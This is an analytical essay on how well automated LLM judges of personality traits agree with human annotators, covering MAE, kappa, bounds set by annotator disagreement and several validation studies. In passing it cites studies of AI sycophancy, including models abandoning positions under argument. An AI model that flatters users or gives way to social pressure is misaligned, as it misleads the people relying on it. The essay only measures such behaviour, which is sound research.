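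In Kang and colleagues' video test, every video had a score for every trait, and accuracy and MAE used the same five-level labels. Averaged over 27 models, the traits ranked in the same order on both measures, except that agreeableness and conscientiousness tied on MAE. The models did best on extraversion, with 54.5% accuracy and an MAE of 0.51, and worst on neuroticism, with 37.7% and 0.87. This fits the idea that Molchanova and colleagues' measures diverge partly because they cover different texts, though the averaging may hide disagreements between the measures within individual models.

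### Conscientiousness: the right group but the wrong strength?

"Cannot tell" answers don't explain why conscientiousness has such a high MAE. The judge and the annotators chose different numbered groups for conscientiousness in only about 5% of the texts, a smaller share than for any other trait except agreeableness.

Those few errors may have been very large. In the wider collection of generated texts, the judge detected conscientiousness in 75% of Claude's texts and 57% of Mixtral's, so suppose the judge and the annotators both gave a number to half of the scored sample. If every wrong group meant an error of four points, the most the scale allows, these errors would add 0.05 × 4 / 0.5 = 0.4 to the MAE, leaving 0.65 unexplained.

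The rest of the error would have to come from texts the judge put in the right group. Its scores for those texts would be off by about 0.7 points on average, and the most they could be off by is one point if all three annotators chose that group. The judge would then resemble judge A in the earlier example, which always got the direction right but confused mild with strong. This is plausible because the rubric describes only the ends of the scale. If the judge gave +2 to anyone who mentioned a schedule and people usually gave +1, the groups would match but the MAE would be close to 1.

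Split votes may also contribute, because F1 depends on the annotators' vote and MAE on their average rating. A judge that gives +2 to a text rated −2, +2 and +2 matches the vote exactly but is 1.33 points from the average. Both this explanation and the one based on strength are conjecture, because the published results don't include the judge's scores for individual texts. A five-by-five table of judge scores against human votes would show how often the judge confused +1 with +2.

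The share of opposite labels (low versus high) is easy to report and would help too. For conscientiousness, it would show whether a few reversals were inflating the MAE. In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled users' Big Five traits as low, medium or high from their profiles, and GPT-5.4 labelled them again as a check. The two models agreed on 84% of the labels and never gave opposite ones, so every mismatch was one level apart, which implies an MAE of 0.16 levels. This shows only that the two models agreed, and they could share the same mistakes.

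If the judge does confuse mild with strong ratings, a team could ignore its finer distinctions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats a judge's numerical scores as unreliable at fine resolution and uses the judge only as a three-way filter, which had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.82 against human labels. For conscientiousness, the distinctions lost by grouping scores might be mostly error. Grouping would help much less for neuroticism, where the grouped ratings are also poor.

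### Does annotator disagreement explain neuroticism?

Molchanova and colleagues point out that the judge's worst trait also had low agreement among the annotators. The judge may have done badly on that trait because people couldn't agree on the right answer.

Annotators agreed about as well on extraversion as on neuroticism, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.57 for groups and 0.62 and 0.59 for presence. Yet the judge did better on extraversion, with an MAE of 0.88 against 1.77 and a group F1 of 0.65 against 0.50. If annotator disagreement, as kappa measures it, were the main cause, the judge should have done about equally badly on both traits.

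The test isn't conclusive, because Fleiss' kappa treats every disagreement alike. When the annotators disagreed, they might have mostly chosen neighbouring groups on extraversion and opposite ends of the scale on neuroticism, and kappa could still be the same for both traits. The human–human MAE, the average distance between two annotators' ratings of the same text, would settle this, but the study doesn't report it.

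Still, ordinary disagreement doesn't convincingly explain an MAE of 1.77. If four annotators ignored the text and each chose −2 or +2 at random, each one's rating would differ from the average of the other three by 2.0 points on average. The judge's error was nearly that large, even though the annotators' kappa of 0.57 shows that they agreed far more often than they would have by chance.

The judge probably also did worse than if it had always answered 0. The MAE for always answering 0 is the average distance of the human scores from the middle of the scale, which would be 1.2 if people used all five scores equally often. It could reach the judge's 1.77 only if nearly every text had an average human score close to −2 or +2.

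### The missing rule for "cannot tell"

The neuroticism MAE is also hard to reconcile with the judge's group matches. If all three annotators chose the judge's group, its score can be at most one point from their average. If it chose a different group, the error can be as much as four points. Even with every error at its maximum, an MAE of 1.77 would require different groups for about 26% of the texts that both sides scored:

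0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 4 ≈ 1.77

By the earlier subtraction, about 10% of all the neuroticism texts had numbers in different groups. For these to make up 26% of the texts that both sides scored, no more than about 39% of all the texts could have had a score from both. This is possible, since Molchanova and colleagues found no detectable markers of neuroticism in nearly half of the generated texts. But it is unlikely that almost every error was as large as it could be. (Split votes would loosen the limit somewhat, because one dissenting annotator can pull the average away from the group that won.)

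The researchers' handling of "cannot tell" may therefore have raised the MAE, but they don't explain how they handled it. Counting it as 0 would not be enough to explain the reported MAE. An error on a text with a number from only one side could then be at most two points, and with every error at its maximum the MAE would be 0.53 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.37 × 2 = 1.67. They may instead have averaged whatever numbers the annotators gave, even if the majority had answered "cannot tell". One annotator's guess of +2 could then become the label for a text that the other two had declined to score, and a judge that gave it −2 would be four points off.

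This matters when comparing the study with others, because an MAE that covers only texts with clear evidence doesn't measure the same performance as one that includes single guesses, even on the same scale. The rule could also change how the five traits compare, because the share of texts with a number from only one side ranges from about 12% to 37% across them.

### Why neuroticism might be harder for the judge

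Molchanova and colleagues suggest that high neuroticism shows mainly in direct actions and emotional responses, which language models can't display. They also suggest that models default to the role of an assistant, which calls for high agreeableness and low neuroticism. These ideas could explain why the texts contain so little neuroticism, but they don't directly explain why the judge and the annotators scored the same text so differently.

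For about 37% of the neuroticism texts, only one side gave a score, the largest share for any trait. This might be because the two sides had different thresholds for scoring weak evidence. For example, if a text says that its author "handles setbacks calmly", one reader might infer low neuroticism while another might decide there is too little evidence to give a score. The instructions required high confidence but didn't specify how much evidence was enough.

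Other models have also had trouble with neuroticism. It was the hardest trait in Kang and colleagues' video test, where even the strongest models got only 50–58% of its ratings exactly right. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had five language models decide from essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts whether a trait was present or absent. Openness and agreeableness were relatively easy, while extraversion and neuroticism remained difficult. The two easy traits also had the lowest MAE in Molchanova and colleagues' study, though with only five traits the overlap might be a coincidence.

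Di Cursi and colleagues also found that accuracy and F1 averaged over the two classes hid large differences between how well models recognized a trait's presence and its absence. More detailed prompts, for instance, made the models more likely to call a trait present. The researchers recommend looking at recall for each class. The weighted averages for Molchanova and colleagues' judge also can't show whether it missed high neuroticism, missed low neuroticism or put too many texts in the middle.

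### The matrices compare something else

The study's confusion matrices compare the trait levels that the prompts requested (rows) with the levels that the judge detected (columns). They don't compare the judge with people. *Simulating Personality with Large Language Models* (Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues), the guide to the study's software, describes the matrices as a way to assess how accurately models imitate the traits in their prompts.

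An error in such a matrix has two possible causes. If the prompt requested high neuroticism and the judge detected low, the writing model may have failed to express the trait, or the judge may have failed to detect it. Molchanova and colleagues report that most models consistently came across as low in neuroticism even when the prompt set it high. Because the judge put only 53% of the neuroticism texts in the same group as the annotators did, the matrices alone can't show how much of this result came from the writing models.

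GPT-4o judged its own texts along with those of the other three models, so it may have favoured its own. Kang and colleagues checked for favouritism in a different task, in which GPT-4o-mini scored models' written explanations of personality ratings from 1 to 10. It gave GPT-4o and itself about one point more than two judges from other companies did. But those judges were stricter with every model, by about 0.7 and 1.0 points, so GPT-4o-mini favoured its own family by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points. This is fairly reassuring, although the task measured the quality of explanations rather than the strength of a trait. Molchanova and colleagues' human ratings covered all four writing models equally, so separate results for each would have tested for favouritism directly.

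The judge, GPT-4o, is now outdated. OpenAI (2026) announced its removal from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the first version available to developers. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining two on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The F1 and MAE values describe GPT-4o with one set of instructions, and a newer model could be better or worse on any of the five traits.

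OpenAI advises developers to run the same requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching. For a trait judge, this would only show how closely the new model reproduces GPT-4o's scores, including its errors on neuroticism. To find out whether the new model is more accurate, a team would have to repeat the comparison with human ratings.

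## How far does disagreement among annotators limit a judge?

Disagreement among annotators limits a judge because no judge can match two people who score the same text differently. But the limit is looser than many researchers assume, because a judge can be closer to each annotator than the annotators are to one another. Ines, Paul and Ruth scored the market text 0, 1 and 2, so the average difference between two of their scores is 1.33 points. If a judge scores it 1, the average difference between its score and theirs is only 0.67 points.

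### The supposed ceiling

*Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992) presents an early version of the idea that human agreement is the ceiling for a machine. It covers programs that work out which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "crane" means the bird or the machine. The lower bound was the accuracy of a program that ignored the sentence and always picked the word's most common meaning, which was right about 75% of the time on ambiguous words. The upper bound was the rate at which people agree, on the assumption that this rate limits how well anyone can measure a program's performance.

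The upper bound depended heavily on the task. In an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences by the meaning of a word and agreed only 68% of the time, which put the upper bound below the lower bound. Gale and colleagues then asked five people an easier question, whether two passages used a word in the same sense. Their answers matched the majority's 96.8% of the time.

This was a claim about measurement, that a high score against an unreliable answer key doesn't mean much. Later researchers claimed that agreement among annotators also limits how accurate a program can be. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that assert this limit, including one in which average human agreement "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*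 (2016) made a similar claim its main hypothesis.

Boguslav and Cohen searched for evidence behind the claim, with help from a professional search service, and found none. They did find six papers with 20 systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Across these systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median performance was 0.84. Some of the comparisons may be uneven, because researchers usually compare a system's F1 with the annotators' agreement. If agreement is measured with kappa, the comparison is fair only when chance agreement is close to zero.

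Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using kappa to measure both a model's agreement with annotators and the annotators' agreement with each other. They simulated two annotators who labelled items 0 or 1. Each item had a number, and the higher it was, the more likely an annotator was to answer 1. They trained a simple model on the annotators' labels and tested it on new items. Kappa averaged about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the annotators themselves.

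The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes gave the less likely one. Noise from both annotators adds to their disagreement with each other, but only one annotator's noise adds to that annotator's disagreement with the model.

In further simulations, Richie and colleagues varied how noisy the annotators were, how much their thresholds differed, how much information the model lacked, and whether the model's own answers were noisy. The model's performance exceeded the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. In the other eight, the model lacked some of the information that the annotators used. However, these models learned from the annotators' labels, an advantage that a trait judge working only from a rubric lacks.

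Agreement still predicts performance. In the first simulation, the model did better in runs where the annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.48). Boguslav and Cohen found a similar correlation, 0.51, across all the published systems they collected. These correlations may be why the ceiling seems plausible.

### The lowest possible MAE

Suppose two people rate a text a and b, and the judge gives it j. The judge's distances from the two people must add up to at least the distance between them:

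$$\lvert j-a\rvert + \lvert j-b\rvert \ \ge\ \lvert a-b\rvert$$

By the triangle inequality, the absolute differences between a judge's score for a text and two raters' scores must add up to at least the absolute difference between the raters' scores. Averaging over all the texts and dividing by two shows that the judge's MAE, averaged over the two raters, can't be lower than half their human–human MAE. This holds for any two raters, however careful they are.

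The part of the judge's MAE above this floor is how far its scores fall outside the two human ratings on average, and it can be calculated from the three MAEs. If the judge's score is between the two ratings or equal to one of them, its average distance from them is half the gap between the raters. If the score is outside them, the average distance is half the gap plus the distance to the nearer rating. For example, if two people give 0 and 1 and the judge gives 2, its average distance is 1.5, which is half the gap (0.5) plus the one point by which it exceeds the higher rating.

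A judge can reach the floor by copying one of the raters exactly, but it normally has to score a text without knowing who will rate it or what scores they will give. Suppose the raters are interchangeable, so that each rating of a text is an independent draw from the same pool of ratings. The judge's best answer is then the median of the pool, as shown earlier. We write H for the human–human MAE.

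- The best judge's MAE can't be higher than H. One person's rating is itself a guess at the other's, and no guess does better on average than the median.
- It can't be lower than H/2, because the triangle inequality also applies when j is the median.

The spread of opinions determines where it falls in this range. If half the pool would give a text 0 and half +1, two people differ by 0.5 on average, and the best judge is also off by 0.5, or 100% of that. If nine in ten would give 0 and one in ten +1, two people differ by 0.18 on average, and a judge that answers 0 is off by 0.10, or 56%. For normally distributed ratings, the figure is 1/√2, or about 71%, because the difference between two independent ratings has √2 times the spread of a single rating. For a large pool that splits like the ten readers in the earlier example, H is 1.7 and the best judge's MAE is 1.3, or 76% of H.

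A judge whose MAE against human ratings equals the MAE between human annotators agrees with people about as closely as another person would, but it can usually still improve.

### Limits on exact matches and correlation

There are similar limits on exact agreement. Let p_c be the share of the pool that would give a text the score c. Two people match with probability Σp_c². The best judge gives the most common score, which matches one person with probability p_max. Then:

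$$\sum_c p_c^2 \ \le\ p_{\max} \ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

The left inequality holds because no p_c is larger than p_max, and the right one holds because p_max² is one of the terms in the sum. Both still hold after averaging over texts, because the average of several numbers' square roots is never more than the square root of the numbers' average. So if two people match on a share A of the texts, the best judge matches one person on a share between A and √A. If two people agree on 49% of the texts, the best judge matches one person on between 49% and 70% of them.

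For correlation, treat each rating X as the text's average in the whole pool, T, plus an error that has nothing to do with the judge. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in one person's ratings that comes from T. It is also the correlation we would expect between two people. The correlation between T and X is √R, and the judge can only track X through T:

$$\text{corr}(j,X) = \text{corr}(j,T)\,\sqrt{R} \ \le\ \sqrt{R}$$

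If two people correlate at 0.5, a judge that knew every text's average would correlate with one person at 0.71.

### Labels from several raters

Averaging several ratings makes the label less noisy. The random error in the mean of k ratings has 1/√k times the spread of the error in one rating. If the errors are normal and independent, the lowest possible MAE falls to H/√(2k), and the highest possible correlation rises to the square root of kR/(1 + (k − 1)R).

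| Raters averaged | Lowest MAE, as a share of H | Highest correlation if two raters correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 41% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 9 | 24% | 0.95 |

These MAE limits are for a judge that can give fractional scores. A judge restricted to whole numbers also has the rounding error described earlier, and adding raters doesn't remove it.

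A judge will tend to agree more closely with an averaged or majority label than two people agree with each other, because that label is less noisy than one person's rating. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, had four annotators check a judge on 38 complete responses. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.63, and the judge's kappa with their majority label was 0.70. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that the judge matches the annotators at least as closely as they match one another, because the first compares individuals with each other and the second compares the judge with a majority. The judge's kappa also leaves out three responses on which the annotators were evenly split.

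A fairer method is to compare the judge with each annotator separately, or to compare each annotator with the majority of the others, as some formal tests for accepting a judge do.

The choice of label can greatly change a result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert is a poor measure of accuracy because it becomes more likely as the panel grows.

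### A judge that scores above both raters

Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) published enough figures in *Principal Trait Analysis* to apply these limits to a real trait judge. They used language models to identify traits in how students work with an AI tutor, such as how much context a student gives when asking for help. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then scored each session from 1 to 5 on each trait. To check the model's scores, they had two volunteers with experience in computer science tutoring rate 10 sessions on 10 traits, using the same scoring guidelines.

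| Comparison | Same score | One point apart | Two or more apart | MAE | Judge's signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and rater 2 | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.94 | – |
| Judge and rater 1 | 26% | 34% | 40% | 1.30 | +0.56 |
| Judge and rater 2 | 33% | 42% | 25% | 1.00 | +0.76 |

With a human–human MAE of 0.94, a judge's average MAE against the two raters cannot be lower than half that, or 0.47. This judge's average MAE is 1.15, so its scores fell an average of 0.68 points outside the range between the two human ratings. Even an ideal judge's scores would sometimes fall outside that range by chance. If the raters were interchangeable and their ratings normally distributed, an ideal judge's MAE would be about 0.66. Disagreement between the raters could then account for a little over half of this judge's error.

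The judge also falls short of its limits on the other measures. The best possible judge would match one rater exactly on 43% to 66% of the ratings, but this one averaged 30%. The raters' Spearman correlation with each other was 0.62, which would allow a judge to reach roughly 0.79. This judge reached 0.35 with rater 1 and 0.60 with rater 2.

Much of the judge's error comes from scoring too high. Splitting each MAE into overshoot and undershoot gives 0.93 and 0.37 against rater 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 against rater 2. The overshoot is nearly the same for both raters, so it probably isn't one rater's quirk. The judge's bias (overshoot minus undershoot) is 0.20 points smaller against rater 1, which means rater 1 scored that much higher than rater 2 on average. This difference is small compared with the human–human MAE, so the raters disagreed mostly about particular sessions rather than about how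 generous to be.

The judge was within one point of rater 2 on 75% of the ratings, while the two people were within one point of each other on only 70%. This is because the judge ordered the sessions much as rater 2 did but tended to score them too high, and within-one agreement still counts a score that is one point too high as agreement. The two people gave the same score more often, but when they differed, they were more likely to be far apart. MAE, which counts one-point errors, is slightly lower between the two people than between the judge and rater 2 (0.94 against 1.00). The difference in within-one agreement is only five ratings out of 100, all from the same 10 sessions, so it could easily be chance.

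The results for individual traits are a warning against treating human agreement as the standard to beat.

| Trait | Human–human MAE | Judge's average MAE | Distance outside the human ratings | Judge's signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking conceptual clarification | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.90 | +0.85 |
| Giving specific evidence of errors | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.60 | +0.75 |
| Seeking concrete understanding | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1.00 | +1.25 |
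| Giving context with help requests | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.40 | +0.55 |
| Elaborating on a question's context | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.50 | +0.35 |
| Giving task-specific detail | 1.70 | 1.05 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| **All ten traits** | **0.94** | **1.15** | **0.68** | **+0.66** |

The judge's MAE is lower than the human–human MAE on the three traits on which people agreed least. On task-specific detail, the two raters' weighted kappa was −0.02, no better than chance. When ratings are 1.7 points apart on average, a judge that stays near the middle of the scale will often score between them without reading closely.

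Across all ten traits, the correlation between the human–human MAE and the judge's MAE is zero. Each trait has only 10 sessions, so noise could hide a real link. Still, this result, like the gap between neuroticism and extraversion in Molchanova and colleagues' study, suggests that the traits a judge rates worst needn't be the ones people find hardest to rate.

### A judge with a lower MAE than the annotators

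Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, report a judge with a lower MAE than the annotators had with each other. Entity alignment means deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. One of their examples pairs the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* with the film series of the same name. The two researchers scored 102 pairs from 0 to 10 under three sets of instructions, without seeing each other's scores. Their MAE with each other was 0.38. Claude Opus 4.7's MAE was 0.23, but this was measured against the mean of their two scores.

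The mean of two ratings is halfway between them, so each annotator was 0.19 from it on average. The judge was slightly further from the mean than the annotators were. This comparison isn't fair to the judge either, because the mean is calculated from the annotators' own scores.

The annotators' 0.38 should be compared with the judge's MAE against each annotator separately, averaged over the two. The published numbers give only a range for that average. It is at least 0.23, because the average distance to two points is never less than the distance to their midpoint, and at most 0.23 + 0.38/2 = 0.42. Since 0.38 is within that range, the published numbers don't show whether the judge was closer to the annotators than they were to each other.

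Even a clear win would not show that the judge understood the pairs better. A judge can get closer to each annotator's scores by avoiding individual quirks, as Richie and colleagues' simple model did. The scores in this study were also bunched near the ends of the scale, with annotators averaging 9.8 for matching pairs and 1.9 for the others. When most pairs are easy, a judge can have a low MAE and still rate the hard ones badly.

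Finding that a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other can mislead too. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether language models abandon a position under various kinds of argument. On 30 responses, two people labeling whether the model had given in agreed with a kappa of 0.395, and the judge's kappas with people ranged from 0.405 to 0.469. The study infers that the errors came mainly from ambiguous labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge.

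Ambiguity probably played a large part, since most disagreements were about partial cases. But the similar kappas don't rule out a substantial failure by the judge. If people gave yes and no labels equally often and all the responses were equally hard, the best judge's kappa would be about √0.395, or 0.63. A judge at 0.44 agrees with people as well as another person does, but it could still improve considerably.

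### When people agree and the judge doesn't

When annotators agree almost perfectly, their disagreement can't explain a judge's low correlation with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine annotators scored, from 0 to 100, 300 answers written by a very small language model. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, so a judge could correlate at about 0.98 with one annotator and even higher with the mean of all nine. The two judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reached only 0.28 and 0.34 with the mean, and nearly all of that gap must come from the judges.

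Both judges were consistent when they scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. LLaMA was the more consistent judge, but its scores were further from people's, so repeating a judge's scoring would not have revealed its disagreement with people. A larger, newer judge might do much better on the same answers.

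When annotators agree on some items more than others, researchers can look at the undisputed items separately. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, had a language model write 3,000 statements in the style of Reddit posts, each meant to show a high or low level of a narrow trait such as adventurousness. Psychology students, three per statement, chose one of four labels to record whether it did so. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, now an old model, chose from the same labels and matched the majority label on 76.2% of the statements on which all three students agreed and on 51.6% of the others.

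Overall, the model was right 66.6% of the time, which implies that the students were unanimous on about 61% of the statements. About 43% of the model's errors were on those unanimous statements, so disagreement among the students can't explain all its errors. However, three people can still agree by chance on a statement that would divide a larger group.

The model also fell short of the limits for exact agreement, matching a student's label 63% of the time. Two students gave the same label 70.1% of the time, so the best possible judge would match one student between 70% and 84% of the time.

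More recent judges also do better on undisputed items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. A judge that gave yes-or-no answers scored 0.755 when the most common label had only two votes, 0.80 when it had three or four, and 0.93 when all five agreed. For the sycophancy judge in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, kappa was 0.70 against the majority label and 0.93 on items where all four annotators agreed.

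This pattern has two likely causes, which often occur together. A disputed label is less reliable, since one more annotator could have changed it, and a text that divides people may also be harder for a judge. Accuracy on unanimous items helps identify the judge's own errors, but it overstates how well the judge will do on a whole collection.

### Noise and differences of view

When Paul gives the market text 1 and Ruth gives it 2, the difference may be noise. Ruth might give it 1 if she saw it again next week. Or they may have a lasting disagreement, because Ruth thinks chatting to strangers is a sign of strong extraversion and Paul doesn't.

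Having people rate some texts twice helps to separate the two. Differences between one person's two ratings are noise, while differences between two people's ratings contain both noise and differences of view. Squared differences make the split easy, because independent sources of variance add up. Suppose the average squared difference is 0.4 when the same person rates a text twice and 1.0 when two people rate it. Noise then accounts for 40% of the disagreement between people, and lasting differences account for the other 60%. (If people remember their earlier answers, this will underestimate the noise.)

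Both kinds of disagreement occur in practice. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers in four different language tasks. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with other people's in 16 of 17 datasets, which suggests that much of the disagreement between people was more than noise.

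The distinction matters because a judge can learn a view but can't predict noise. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that the usual agreement between experts did not limit models trained to spot abnormal recordings of brain activity in one dataset. A single team had labelled that dataset, and according to the study, a model can learn to reproduce one team's judgement even if other experts would disagree. Similarly, a judge with examples of Ruth's ratings could learn to score chatting to strangers as she does, which would bring it closer to Ruth but further from Paul.

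Adding raters also helps less when annotators hold different views than when their ratings are noisy. Averaging many noisy ratings gives a stable score, but if half the annotators share Ruth's view and half share Paul's, the average is a compromise that neither group holds. Richie and colleagues found that the more their simulated annotators' thresholds differed, the more the model exceeded the annotators' agreement, because it learned a threshold between the two. A judge can therefore exceed human agreement by a wide margin without resolving the disagreement.

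A clearer rubric can remove some of these differences. For example, a sentence on what separates a 1 from a 2 might bring Paul's and Ruth's ratings closer. If they still disagree about what extraversion is, it makes more sense to report the judge's error against each person's ratings than to treat their average as the truth. Ikram and colleagues' volunteers rated each session once, so there is no way to tell how much of their 0.94 was noise.

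### Agreement on the wrong answer

If each item has a right answer, low agreement proves that some annotators are wrong. Two people who are both right give the same answer, so if they match on a share A of the items, their average accuracy can't be higher than (1 + A)/2. Ikram and colleagues' two raters matched on 43% of their ratings, so their average accuracy was at most about 72%. By the triangle inequality, the raters' average distance from the true score must also be at least half their human–human MAE. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) also uses annotators' agreement to put an upper bound on their average accuracy.

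High agreement between annotators does not guarantee that their ratings are correct, because two people can make the same mistake. Ravideshik and Kejriwal could check this because their pairs had known answers. Their kappa with each other was 0.90, but their average scores were wrongly high for about 17% of the pairs that did not match. On such a pair, a judge would get a lower MAE against their average scores by repeating the mistake than by giving the right answer.

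Trait scores can rarely be checked against known answers, so shared mistakes are hard to find. If a rubric treated every mention of other people as a sign of extraversion, careful annotators would agree closely and all overrate someone who complains about a crowded train. A judge using the same rubric would agree with them. Adding annotators would not help, since they would follow the same rule.

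Language models share mistakes as well. The two judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either did with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60, while the kappa between people was 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. Checking one model only against the other would have made the labels look far more reliable than the comparison with people supports.

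## How well do automated trait judges agree with people in other studies?

Other recent validations of trait judges mostly report good agreement with people, but they often test the judge on an easier task than the one its scores are later used for. The main result is usually a correlation, a kappa or a share of correct choices, none of which gives the size of the judge's errors in scale points.

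### Pairs from opposite ends of the scale

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that tracks a trait such as sycophancy. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) find one by having a model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers. Adding it to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait. To measure this effect, they have GPT-4.1-mini score how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100.

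Researchers checked one automated judge by showing people pairs of answers that it had scored far apart, for example one below 20 and one above 70, and asking which showed more of the trait. People almost always chose the answer with the higher score.

This rules out a judge that ignores the trait or has the scale backwards, but it is weak evidence about scores in the middle. Suppose a judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points (an MAE of about 16). If it scores two answers 10 and 80, people would reverse the order about 0.7% of the time. If it scores them 45 and 55, people would reverse the order 36% of the time. A test using only pairs like the first would show over 99% agreement.

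A distorted scale is even harder to detect. A judge could give 20 to every answer that people would score 50 and still pass every comparison, as long as it ranked the answers in the right order. People in this kind of test choose between answers without scoring them, so the results can't be used to calculate an MAE or a confusion matrix of trait levels.

Later work with the same judge depends on its accuracy near the middle of the scale. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when persona vectors appear during a model's training, partly by measuring the share of answers that GPT-4.1-mini scores at 50 or more. They report high agreement between the judge and human ratings, and they repeated the analysis with a second model as judge. But if a judge scored every answer 15 points too low, the answers that people would score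 between 50 and 65 would fall below the cutoff. That share would drop even though the answers would stay in the same order.

Their other measure is safer. It is the rise in the average score when they add the vector, and a constant offset cancels out of that subtraction. (A judge that squeezes its scores towards the middle would still make the rise look too small.)

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, also rely on averages. They compared two places in a model where a persona vector can be added. GPT-4.1-mini scored 200 answers per trait for both the trait and coherence, in five separate runs. They too report that its scores are consistent with human evaluations. With this many answers, random errors mostly cancel, so the averages could show which place works better even if the judge's MAE is large. Averaging would not remove an error that depends on the method.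 Strong steering made the text incoherent, and if a judge mistook incoherent text for a weak trait, it would score whichever method produced more of it too low. Comparing the judge with people on pairs of fluent answers would not reveal this error.

### Equal averages and a high correlation

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, went further and had people score the answers. They extracted ten persona vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait (for example, outgoing and solitary for extraversion). For each vector, they collected a model's answers to five questions at four steering strengths, 200 answers in all. Three experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the steering strength or anyone else's scores. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same answers with the same rubric.

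| Trait | Experts' mean | GPT-4.1-mini's mean | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 4.28 | 4.35 | 0.88 |
| Careless | 2.22 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| Outgoing | 3.47 | 3.50 | 0.94 |
| Self-interested | 2.38 | 2.35 | 0.89 |
| Nervous | 2.82 | 2.75 | 0.93 |
| **All ten vectors** | **3.29** | **3.28** | **0.91** |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the judges accurately rate how strongly an answer shows a trait, with no systematic tendency to score too high or too low. The second part is well supported, since GPT-4.1-mini's mean was within 0.07 points of the experts' mean on every trait, and Claude's was within 0.08. But large errors in opposite directions can cancel and leave a signed bias near zero, and the study reports neither an MAE for single answers nor a confusion matrix.

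The high correlation doesn't show how often or by how much the judge's scores differ from people's. Suppose people score five answers 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, and a judge scores them 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Both means are 3 and the correlation is 1, yet the judge gets four of the five answers wrong and has an MAE of 0.8. It avoids the ends of the scale, as language models often do.

The correlation allows a rough estimate of the real judge's MAE. If two sets of scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation s, their mean squared difference is 2(1 − r)s², where r is the correlation. With r = 0.91 and a standard deviation of one point, the mean squared difference is 0.18, and the MAE is about 0.34 if the errors are normally distributed. If the judge's scores had half the experts' spread, the MAE would be about 0.47. If both had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would be about 0.51. Any of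 these would probably be good enough for comparing steering strengths, but a team acting on single answers would need to know which one is right.

The choice of answers also raised the correlation. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score answers from 0 to 100, and its average scores for carelessness at the four steering strengths were 0.7, 2.8, 83.8 and 96.2. A judge that could only tell the two lower settings from the two higher ones would correlate at 0.995 with those four averages. Ordinary answers from one chatbot are likely to be much more alike, and a judge with the same errors would have a lower correlation on them. GPT-4.1-mini's two lowest correlations with the experts were for dependable and self-interested, the two traits whose 0 to 100 scores changed least with steering. The correlations differ little between traits, though, and carelessness had the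 third-lowest despite its wide range of scores.

The experts scored answers to scenarios based on a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5, but many of the study's other results use scores from 0 to 100, which came from different questions and a different rubric. For the self-interested vector, the four averages on the 0 to 100 scale have a mean of 11.5, equivalent to about 1.5 on the 1 to 5 scale. On the questionnaire scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini's mean at the same four strengths was 2.35. The scenarios may have brought out more self-interest, but the experts' agreement with the judge on one scale doesn't establish that they would agree with it on the other.

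### Discarding the middle scores

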